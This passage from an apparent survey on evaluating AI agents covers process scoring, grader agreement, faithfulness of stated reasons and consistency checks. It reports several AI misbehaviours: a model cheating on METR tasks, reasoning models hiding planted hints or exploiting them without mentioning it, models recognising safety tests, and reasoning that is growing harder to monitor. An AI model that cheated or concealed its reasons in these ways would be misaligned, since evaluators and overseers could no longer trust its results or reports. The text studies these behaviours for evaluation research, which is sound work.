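Wu and colleagues tested 21 models in more than 16,000 runs, with three attempts at each task. Process scores correlated with success at r = 0.466, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The square of this is 0.22, so differences in process score account for about 22% of the variation in success. The scoring method itself produces some of the correlation, because Claude Opus 4.8 had access to the correct solution when it wrote the rubrics, and the marks for the last turn depend partly on how complete the answer is.

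One lucky pass had a perfect task score but a process score of 0.38. The agent spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before it found the answer by chance. It's hard to tell how common such runs are, because the researchers write that their threshold filters "21.2% of lucky passes", which could mean either that 21.2% of successful runs were lucky or that the threshold catches only about a fifth of the lucky ones.

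Claude Opus 4.8 also graded the runs, including its own, and had the highest process score on the text-only tasks, 0.670 to Claude Opus 4.7's 0.660. Scores from four AI graders had an average correlation of 0.81, so the ranking probably doesn't depend much on the choice of grader. But even a slight bias toward its own style could explain Claude Opus 4.8's lead of 0.01.

### Lucky passes in software repair

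Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, looked for lucky passes among agents that repair software. They collected runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports whose final check runs tests on the repaired program. Forty-seven of the tasks had at least five successful runs to use as a reference. Those 47 tasks had 1,815 runs in total, of which 1,136 passed.

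The program AgentLens labels each step an agent takes as exploring, implementing, verifying or organising. The label depends on what came before, so reading a file counts as exploring at first but as verifying once the agent has edited that file. AgentLens then merges successful runs of the same task into a branching map, leaving out the run it is grading. Runs that start the same way share a path, which splits where they differ.

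Scores range from 0 to 100. A run can earn up to 65 points for resembling the reference runs, 25 for orderly progress and 10 for passing the tests. Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run lucky if it scores below 47. By this measure, 122 of the 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) were lucky. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

These five runs all passed the same task, which was to fix a bug in a Python library called requests:

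| Model | Score | Steps | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 | 11 | Found the faulty line, fixed it, added a test and ran the relevant tests |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67 | 28 | Fixed the bug after exploring more than it needed to |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 4 | Edited the code and stopped without testing it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 32 | 6 | Wrote a script to reproduce the bug but didn't edit the source code |
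| GPT-4.1 | 22 | 34 | Read and searched files repeatedly without an edit |

The last two rows are puzzling, because an agent can't fix a bug in the source code without changing it. Perhaps the tests pass even without a repair, in which case passing them means little. Or the low scores may be wrong because AgentLens missed the edits. Sahoo and colleagues don't explain this. This task accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes, so even if all 16 were mistakes, the overall rate would still be about 9%.

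"Lucky" may also be the wrong word. The hospital robot is lucky when it delivers a sample through the lobby, because 30% of samples sent that way are lost. But an agent that makes a correct repair without testing it may be good at such repairs. Another run labelled lucky was wasteful, but its repair didn't depend on luck. GPT-4.1 made a one-line repair, confirmed by step 43 that it passed the tests, then reread the same directories for 57 more steps.

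Repeating the task is a more direct test of luck. In ClawTrack, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.4% of the text-only tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 46.7% all three times. Claude Opus 4.8 passed fewer at least once (71.6%) but more all three times (51.1%), which makes it the better choice for someone who will run each task once and rely on the result. To check whether the process score measures more than tidiness, evaluators could also have agents repeat tasks they passed and see whether they fail more often after a low-scoring pass than after a high-scoring one.

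### What counts as success

Even the final check depends on what someone decides to count. One ClawTrack task asks the agent to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title. The agent gets a task score of zero if it deletes them without first listing them and asking for confirmation, because Wu and colleagues consider this unsafe. Many people would want the confirmation, but someone who has just given a clear instruction might find it annoying.

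The choice made a much larger difference in June 2026, when the research organisation METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

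Counting cheating as failure seems best for someone deciding whether to give the model real work, because a user wants the work done and doesn't benefit when the model passes a check by cheating. This score may underestimate the model, which could perhaps have done some of those tasks honestly. If the model cheats mostly on hard tasks, discarding the runs where it cheated leaves an estimate based mainly on easier ones. Someone has to examine the steps before choosing between these figures, because a final check that the model passed by cheating can't identify the cheating.

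### Whether process scores add information

In ClawTrack, grading the steps added about 21% to the amount of text that models had to process. An evaluator already knows whether each run passed and what it cost, so grading the steps is worthwhile only if it provides more information than that.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, tested this using a result hidden from both the agents and the graders. Three small models each worked on 158 tasks, and in each task they wrote a test to detect a known bug in a program. The visible result was whether the test ran and failed on the faulty program, as it should. The researchers then applied the real repair, which they had kept hidden. To count as good, a test had to pass on the repaired program and still fail after an unrelated change to the faulty one. Of 1,255 runs, 722 produced a test with the right visible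 result, but only 208 of those tests were good.

The researchers first predicted which tests were good from the visible result and the cost, with an AUROC of 0.826 (guessing would give 0.5). Adding process scores from Qwen3-32B, the largest AI grader they tried, raised this to 0.876, a gain of 0.050 (interval 0.013 to 0.095). Four smaller graders from the same family added between 0.014 and 0.023, which could be due to chance. These had at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), compared with Qwen3-32B's 32 billion. Gemma-3-27B, from another family, added 0.049, so the finding isn't limited to one model.

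Much of the gain was available without an AI grader. When the researchers included simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran tests, using Qwen3-32B as a grader added only 0.020, which could be due to chance. These counts take almost no computation, so evaluators should try them first.

Process scores helped most where the visible result was least informative. Among the 722 tests that correctly failed on the faulty program, 42% of those with above-median process scores were good, compared with 17% of the others. The scores helped identify which runs to distrust but barely helped in choosing the best of several attempts at the same task.

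The study covers one kind of task, and 91% of the good tests came from two software projects. Its agents had at most 14 billion parameters and its graders at most 32 billion, so it provides little evidence of how much the strongest current models would help as graders.

Process scores also depend on whether the grader knows the result. When Qwen3-32B was told the visible result, the AUROC of its process scores alone rose from 0.728 to 0.831. Such scores partly repeat the result, so evaluators should hide it from the grader. Hiding it also protects against outcome bias.

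### Whether graders agree

A process score isn't much use if it depends on who gives it. The share of runs on which two graders agree can be misleading, because graders who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them passes a run. Suppose two graders each pass 80 of 100 runs and agree on 84. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of runs, so

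κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had at least two people grade each of 106 runs by an agent that uses websites. Agreement between graders, measured by kappa, was 0.53 to 0.57 on whether the agent had achieved the user's goal and 0.36 to 0.45 on how well it had gone about the task. Part of the gap may come from converting process scores to pass or fail at a cutoff of 0.8, since two graders who gave 0.79 and 0.81 would count as disagreeing.

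Process is also harder to judge. If an agent finds the right product but can't buy it without a password, Rosset and colleagues give it full marks for process, even though the user didn't get the product. Graders have to separate obstacles the agent couldn't avoid from ones it gave up on too soon, and they can reasonably disagree.

Other researchers report much higher agreement on narrower questions. Wu and colleagues found a kappa of 0.874 among three experts who scored single turns using detailed descriptions of each level. In a study by Sahoo and colleagues, five people and two AI models reached 0.933 on a version of kappa for larger groups, but they only labelled steps by type, such as exploring or verifying, and did not judge their quality.

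A detailed rubric helps graders agree, but the criteria they agree on may be wrong. Rosset and colleagues found that AI-written rubrics often included requirements that nobody had asked for. When a model wrote the rubric and graded the run in a single step, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. The researchers therefore have the model write the rubric before showing it the run.

An AI grader can still find mistakes that people miss. After reading the reasons given by Rosset and colleagues' grader, people changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure. Some of them may have deferred to the grader, but it had probably also found real mistakes by the agent.

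### What the scores can reward by mistake

Comparing a run with earlier successes penalises sound methods that few others have used. Sahoo and colleagues put 15 of their 122 lucky passes in this category, and without them the lucky-pass rate falls from 10.7% to 9.4%. In one of these runs, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it and tested the fix. The run scored only 37, mainly because its steps differed from those in the reference runs. AgentLens also deducts points for going back from testing to reading code, although a good programmer does that when a test gives an unexpected result.

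Process scores can also give an agent credit for appearing careful. AgentLens counts running a test as verification even if the test is unrelated to the repair. An agent could therefore earn credit for checks that would never change what it does next, like the useless X-ray that Baron and Hershey's participants approved of. Yan and colleagues hid all the tool results from the grader, Qwen3-32B, leaving it only the agent's own account and the test the agent submitted. The grader's AUROC fell only from 0.728 to 0.718, so it may have relied heavily on the agent's description of its work, which could be convincing but false.

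These errors become more serious when developers train agents on the scores. Training on feedback about each step, called process supervision, began with mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that models trained on feedback about steps or about answers got similar numbers of school maths problems wrong, but that feedback on answers alone left more errors in the reasoning. Lightman and colleagues reported in 2023 that feedback on steps worked better for harder problems. But an agent's steps can be harder to score than steps in a calculation, which are usually right or wrong. Reading one more file, for example, might be careful or wasteful depending on the project.

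Wu and colleagues tried something similar with agents. They trained three open models on 5,000 successful runs with high process scores, and compared them with copies trained on 5,000 random successful runs. For the largest model, the average task score was 0.637 with the selected runs and 0.551 with the random ones, so choosing runs by process seems to have made it better at the tasks. The gap in average process score was nearly twice as large, with 0.569 for the selected runs and 0.407 for the random ones. But the same AI grader chose the training runs and scored the results, so the model may have learned partly to do whatever this grader scores highly.

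Another grader would help to test this, although it might share the first one's preferences. A hidden result like the one Yan and colleagues used would be better evidence, if developers keep it out of training and someone knows the right result.

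## Checking whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An AI grader that relies on an agent's own account of its work may give good marks to a false story. Evaluators therefore need to know how faithful a system's stated reasons are, meaning how closely they match the reasons that produced its decision. A sensible reason can still be unfaithful. For example, a robot may report that it stopped for a pedestrian when it actually stopped for a painted line on the road.

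### What people mean by an explanation

The word "explanation" can mean a reason given after a decision, the text a model writes while working, or a measurement of the model's internal processing.

When an AI system gives a reason after a decision, it is usually answering someone's question. The reason can show that there is a reasonable case for the decision, which helps anyone who wants to challenge it. But it is weak evidence of what caused the decision, because a language model can write a plausible case for almost any decision, including one it never made.

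Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called a chain of thought. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so this text can influence the decision. But the model might have made the same decision whatever it had written.

Evaluators can measure the numbers inside a neural network instead of relying on the system's own account of its decision, but they need access to the network. These measurements can show whether the network detects a pedestrian. If researchers alter the numbers, they can also show whether the pedestrian affects the decision.

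### Did the robot stop for the pedestrian?

The basic test of a stated reason is to change the factor it cites, or one it omits, and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a delivery robot stops at a crossing and reports that it stopped for a pedestrian. The crossing also has a painted stop line, which the robot doesn't mention. An evaluator with a good simulator could do the following:

1. Replay the original scene several times, to see how consistently the robot stops.
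2. Remove the pedestrian and keep everything else the same.
3. Put the pedestrian back and remove the line.
4. Remove both.
5. As a control, remove something that shouldn't matter, such as a litter bin. If this changes the decision too, the editing itself may be confusing the robot.

Here are invented results for two robots that gave the same explanation, with 20 runs of each scene:

| Scene | Robot A stops | Robot B stops |
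|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and line | 20 | 20 |
| Line only | 20 | 20 |
| Pedestrian only | 20 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Both robots still stop when the pedestrian is removed, so an evaluator who ended the test there might reject both explanations. A second test, with a pedestrian but no line, shows how the robots differ. Robot A still stops, which means that either factor was enough to stop it and its explanation was incomplete. Robot B hardly reacts to pedestrians, so its explanation was unfaithful, and it will probably drive at people who cross where there is no line.

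The test covers only the factors someone thinks to change. If Robot B were really stopping for a shadow beside the line, these four scenes might not reveal it.

### Editing a driving model's reasons

Some experimental driving models take camera images, write a sentence or more of reasoning, and then plan a path for the car. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models by editing that reasoning while keeping the images the same. For example, an edit could replace "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" with a statement that the path was clear.

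A planned path can shift slightly whenever the wording changes, even if the meaning doesn't. The researchers therefore subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect of an edit = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase

They compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. Rewriting the decision in the text of Alpamayo-1.5, a model from the chip company Nvidia, moved its path by an average of 0.64 m more than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 m, so the edit had about 19% of that effect. The table gives the same percentage for each model:

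| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision copied from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| ORION | 7% | −1% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 14% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing the text than to changes in its content. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to both kinds of false decision, and the effect was modest. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no measurable effect of the text on Alpamayo-1.5. The study inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning or accelerating hard, and the planned paths stayed nearly identical as long as the model had either its cameras or a record of the car's recent motion. The two studies edited the text differently, which may explain their different results.

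Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to erase the object that the reasoning cited, then ran three of the models again. The new reasoning never mentioned the erased object, but the new path didn't always match the new reasoning. In one case, the reasoning changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left" while the path stayed about the same. The researchers don't report how often such mismatches happened.

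A simpler check compared the direction given in the unedited text with the side where the planned path ended. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would produce. This may overstate the problem, because a car that nudges left within its lane on a road that bends right will still end up to the right of where it started.

AutoVLA's text and path agreed in 187 of 202 scenes, yet editing the text had little effect on the path. Agreement between a stated reason and an action therefore doesn't show that the reason caused the action. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the text about turning left and the turn itself.

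### Planted hints

With models that answer questions, researchers can add a factor that a faithful explanation ought to mention. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises their results and repeats the test on 12 openly available models. It has four steps:

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer.
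2. The researcher asks again, with a hint that points to a different answer. One of Young's hints claims that a Stanford professor favours that answer, and another claims to come from a stolen answer key.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher counts it as influenced by the hint.
4. A judge, usually another language model, checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

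The score is the share of these switches in which the model acknowledged the hint. If a model switches on 40 questions and acknowledges the hint on 10 of them, it scores 25%. Some switches may happen by chance, so it helps to ask the question again without a hint as a control.

Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint. According to Young, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't evidence that the model has disclosed the hint.

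Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning based on results improved this modestly, then the gains levelled off. When training made a model exploit hints more often to earn reward, the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. That makes sense, because this kind of training rewards a successful shortcut whether or not the model mentions it.

In Young's own test, the 12 models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't clearly better. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but only 35.5% when the hint was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

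These scores depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was less strict and the model may have changed between the two tests. Judging the same answers by a different method raised the overall score from 69.7% to 82.6%. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than comparing them across studies.

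An evaluator who reads only the models' final answers will miss most mentions of the hint. A rough keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this as suppression. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences.

Even a model's written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

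### Unfaithful, or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that tests with planted hints show only whether an explanation is complete. No short text can list everything that influenced a large network, so leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest of the explanation false. In the earlier example, Robot A's explanation was incomplete in this way.

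The researchers gave planted-hint tests to three small models, which didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed their answer. They then replaced the written reasoning in those cases with three dots. For one model and one kind of hint, this changed the answer 60% of the time, so the reasoning often mattered even though it didn't mention the hint. A hint can also influence the answer through the reasoning. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write arguments for an answer, and writing those arguments might then lead it to choose that answer.

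One model mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 attempts on almost 90% of questions. The researchers take this as a sign that many of the omissions come from compression. But a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of its attempts would get a similar result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%, and someone who read only one of its explanations would usually not learn about the hint. The other two models mentioned the professor on fewer than half of the questions, even with 16 attempts, and extra attempts made little difference with the other kinds of hint.

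The objection does show that a failed hint test isn't enough reason to dismiss everything a model writes. Whether an omission matters depends on what the model left out. Suppose a medical program recommends a drug because of an advertisement in the patient's file, but its reasoning gives only medical arguments. Those arguments may also have influenced the decision, but the doctor still needs to know about the advertisement.

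### Looking inside the model

Evaluators may not always have written reasoning to test. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, points out that writing long passages of text is too slow for driving in real time. Some developers therefore train models to reason without writing anything down, so evaluators can examine only the models' behaviour and internal activity.

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) used internal activity to find out why Alpamayo-1.5 often plans to drive into things. They made pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether there was a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. The model's planned paths ran into the obstacle 58.1% of the time at the first six sites and 65.0% of the time at six new sites.

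The model seems to have detected the obstacle, so a detection failure probably doesn't explain its behavior. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the network's visual activity whether an obstacle was present, and it was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.998. The model's written reasoning often mentioned the obstacle too.

To find what did control the plan, they then removed or replaced one input at a time in 120 recordings of real driving. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned driving distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Replacing the written reasoning had the smallest effect. In another simulated test, they turned a stopped vehicle, 8 m ahead of the car, sideways across the lane. The share of written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, yet the car planned to drive 0.41 m further.

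The researchers tested whether the part of the model that plans the path could produce a safe stop. They gave it the obstacle's exact position and steered its calculations towards stopping in time, without retraining the model. Collisions in the plans fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the first six sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. All the remaining failures at the first six sites involved obstacles 8 m away, where a car or truck left no room to stop. So braking couldn't have prevented about a quarter of the original failures there, but the model could have stopped in the rest.

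The problem also appeared when the model could keep revising its plan as it drove. In 24 simulated scenes where a car ahead stopped and the model had to brake, it slowed down but still hit the car in 13. With the added steering, it hit none.

Testing the written reasoning alone could have shown that it had little effect on the plan. The internal measurement showed that the network had registered the obstacle, and the steering experiment showed that the model could stop. An engineer who knew only about the collisions might have bought better cameras, which probably would have helped little.

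But a classifier can find information in a network that the network doesn't use, as Cercola and colleagues acknowledge. The classifier also stopped working in a different simulator. After retraining, it could detect vehicles there but had trouble telling a stopped car that blocked the lane from a moving one. All the obstacles were artificial, so the study doesn't show how often the model would fail on real roads.

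Evaluators can also look for thoughts that a language model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, describes a method that lists the words a model's internal activity makes it more likely to produce, now or later. In safety tests, the list sometimes included "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed that activity, previously hidden harmful behaviour sometimes appeared. In a model they had trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick".

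The researchers describe the method as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it detects only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a short word or part of one. The listed words can also be ambiguous. For example, "trick" might come from a plan to deceive the user or from noticing that somebody else is doing so. Evaluators should treat a listed word as a lead and test it by changing the model's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes.

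### Whether a good decision needs an explanation

Some people think nobody should call a decision good without knowing the reasons behind it. An evaluator who doesn't know the reasons may not be able to tell a sound decision from a lucky one, or predict what the system will do in a new situation. A defendant kept in jail because of a program's score also has a strong claim to know why, even if the program is usually right.

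The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, tested reliability matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't. If a program that nobody understands detects more disease than one that everybody understands, choosing the second will harm some patients whose disease it misses. London would approve each program only for the particular uses in which it has passed tests, as regulators do with drugs.

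One reply is that an update can change a program's decisions overnight, while aspirin remains the same chemical. London's answer is that we should keep checking the program's accuracy while it is in use. This works well for breast screening, which produces thousands of similar cases. It is harder for driverless cars near schools, because the most important situations are rare and a failure can kill someone.

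Both sides discuss a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as safer than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Using these ratings to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. Supporters of explanation point out that doctors can find and correct such a rule in a model they can read. London correctly replies that the prediction was right for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different purpose without testing it. But such a test could itself have harmed patients, and reading the model is a much safer way to discover the problem.

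Another reply to the demand for explanations is that people don't reliably know their own reasons either. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right more than three times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason and, when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. If a decision counted as good only when the decision-maker could report its real causes, many good human decisions wouldn't count either.

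It is fair to object that people don't meet this standard either, but that doesn't make a machine's stated reasons any more accurate. We also have a lifetime's experience of how people behave, which helps us predict what a nurse or a driver will do even when their explanations are wrong. We have much less experience of neural networks, and they can fail in ways that no person would.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of arguments from both sides, finds a compelling case against medical AI that acts on its own without explaining its decisions, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This distinction seems reasonable, since a doctor who makes the final decision can compare the program's advice with other evidence.

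By the definition given at the start, a decision can be good even if nobody can explain it. An explanation is one kind of evidence that the decision was good, and it is most valuable where reliability tests leave gaps. For example, Robot B would have had a perfect record after 10,000 crossings with stop lines. Under London's rule, a regulator would approve it only for crossings like those, which would keep pedestrians safe as long as somebody knew that the stop line was what mattered.

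## Judging decisions that the evaluators could not make themselves

Approving a system because it passes tests, as London recommends, requires someone who can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is difficult when the system is better at the task than its judges. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo won that game, and experts now admire the move. In the fourth game it made more unusual moves, but these were bad, and it lost. During a game, someone weaker than the program may not be able to tell whether an unusual move is good or bad.

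Evaluators also can't always trust the stronger player. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, recommended a rook move for Black in a position from a master-level game. After the move, its estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0%, because White could force checkmate. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found this blunder by comparing the program's evaluations before and after the move, so they didn't need to know the best move themselves (*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, 2023).

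### Answers that can't all be right

Their method uses situations whose right answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. In symbols, a consistency check has the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here the x's are situations, f(x) is the system's answer to x, P is a relation between the situations that a person can verify, and Q is a relation that the correct answers must satisfy when P holds. In chess, P might be that two positions are mirror images with the colours swapped, and Q that both have the same value for the player to move. If the system's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, although the check can't show which. Software engineers already tested ordinary programs this way and called it metamorphic testing. Fluri and colleagues applied it to decisions that people can't grade.

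Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The researchers generated 200,000 positions without pawns, so rotating or mirroring the board should not change the score. Leela's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In a separate test, giving the program eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that deliberately looked for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did, so evaluators of very strong systems will probably need to look for contradictions this way.

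The same idea works for bail, where nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, the records of 1,560 suspects, then made some of the records better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's record worse. We can tell that the model made a mistake in these cases without knowing who deserved bail.

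### When 70% and 45% describe the same event

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% probability that a bridge will open by June and, when asked separately, a 45% probability that it won't. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%.

A trader could exploit this by selling the forecaster two tickets. The forecaster should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bridge opens in time, and 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The trader would receive $1.15 and pay out $1 whether or not the bridge opens in time.

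Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this idea into a score. They calculate the profit a trader could guarantee in a market with a particular pricing rule. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the profit is

V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

In the bridge example, V = −2 ln(√0.385 + √0.135) ≈ 0.024. The researchers count a V of 0.01 or more as a failure. A forecaster would get about 0.01 for giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance, which add up to ten points more than 100%. Chances of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but V is then about 0.057, because a few points change the odds more near 0% or 100%.

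We can't tell from the score which forecast to change. The true probability could be 70%, 55% or something else. Averaging the 70% with the 55% that the second answer implies gives 62.5%, and 37.5% for the opposite. These add up to 100%, but the forecaster has learned nothing new about the bridge.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Language models have often failed such checks. GPT-4's forecasts for an event and its opposite added up to more than 120% or less than 80% in 10.9% of the pairs that Fluri and colleagues tried. Paleka and colleagues found that o1-mini, a later OpenAI model, failed on 58% of pairs based on prediction-market questions, using the stricter standard of V ≥ 0.01. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simple checks, but those checks compare possible outcomes of a single event, which may be easier than keeping separate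 questions consistent.

Paleka and colleagues also compared consistency with accuracy. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate, with a correlation between overall inconsistency and Brier score of 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure.

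The correlation between consistency and accuracy varied widely with the type of check. It was 0.69 to 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain tomorrow given rain today. For a check on the probabilities of an event and its opposite, it was 0.60 and 0.67 on prediction-market questions, but −0.36 and −0.13 on questions from news articles. A forecaster who always says 50% passes this second check perfectly. The researchers tested few forecasters, and part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Consistency therefore seems useful for deciding which forecasters to distrust, but it is a poor substitute for a record of correct forecasts.

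Making a forecaster consistent doesn't necessarily make it accurate. In November 2026, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested several repairs on a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with news searches. Another model wrote related questions for each original one, including its opposite. The forecaster answered them all separately, and the researchers then tried to reconcile the answers. They measured accuracy on 1,587 questions whose outcomes were known by then:

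| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "probabilities add up to 100%" |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them, without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of the forecaster | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's written reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

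Making the forecasts perfectly consistent improved accuracy slightly with one repair and reduced it with another. The trained model did best, but its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7% when the researchers removed the written reasoning. This is plausible because reasoning can give a reader grounds for preferring one forecast that the numbers alone don't provide. For example, the reasoning behind the 70% forecast might mention that the builders have finished the bridge, while the reasoning behind the 45% forecast relies on an old report of delays.

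### Whether choices fit the system's own beliefs and preferences

Evaluators can also test whether a system's choices fit together. Helzner's parameter α measures how strongly a decision-maker favours options with higher expected utility, and estimating it requires neither outcomes nor a list of correct choices. The chance of choosing option r is

P(r) = exp(α × EU(r)) / Σⱼ exp(α × EU(j))

where the sum runs over the available options and EU(r) is the expected utility of r by the system's own beliefs and values. The worst consequence has a value of 0 and the best has a value of 1. The system doesn't state these beliefs and values. The evaluator infers them, together with α, from a large number of choices.

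Helzner tried this in July 2026 on two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, the models chose between gambles with prizes of up to $3. In another, which had no answer key, they chose which of two to four insurance claims most deserved investigation. Helzner collected 300 choices at each of five settings of the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

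For GPT-4o's gambles, α fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. If one of two gambles has an expected utility 0.02 higher than the other, the model would choose it 90% of the time at the lowest temperature and 74% at the highest. A more random model would presumably follow expected utility less closely, so the decline is some evidence that α measures what it should. GPT-4o showed a similar decline with insurance claims. Claude showed no clear decline in either task, but with the claims Helzner could have reliably detected only a change large enough to roughly halve α.

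The method assumes that choices follow the formula with a single α throughout a test, and that at least some options differ in expected utility. The analyst also has to list the possible consequences, rank them from worst to best and choose a plausible range for α in advance. The ranking is a weak point, because choices alone may not show whether the system's goals match it. For example, a program whose goal was to waste the investigators' time could still have a high α.

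Helzner also warns against treating α as a general score for rationality. The models first wrote an assessment of each option and then chose between them, so α describes both steps together. It supports comparisons within one test, but a higher α in a different test doesn't mean a model decides better.

### Counting correct decisions without an answer key

Sometimes nobody can look up whether a decision was right, but experiments can provide evidence. If an AI agent edits a program to make it faster, for example, the program's running time will vary between trials, so a small improvement may be hard to detect. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, November 2026) shows how to estimate the share of correct decisions from such noisy measurements without establishing which decisions were correct.

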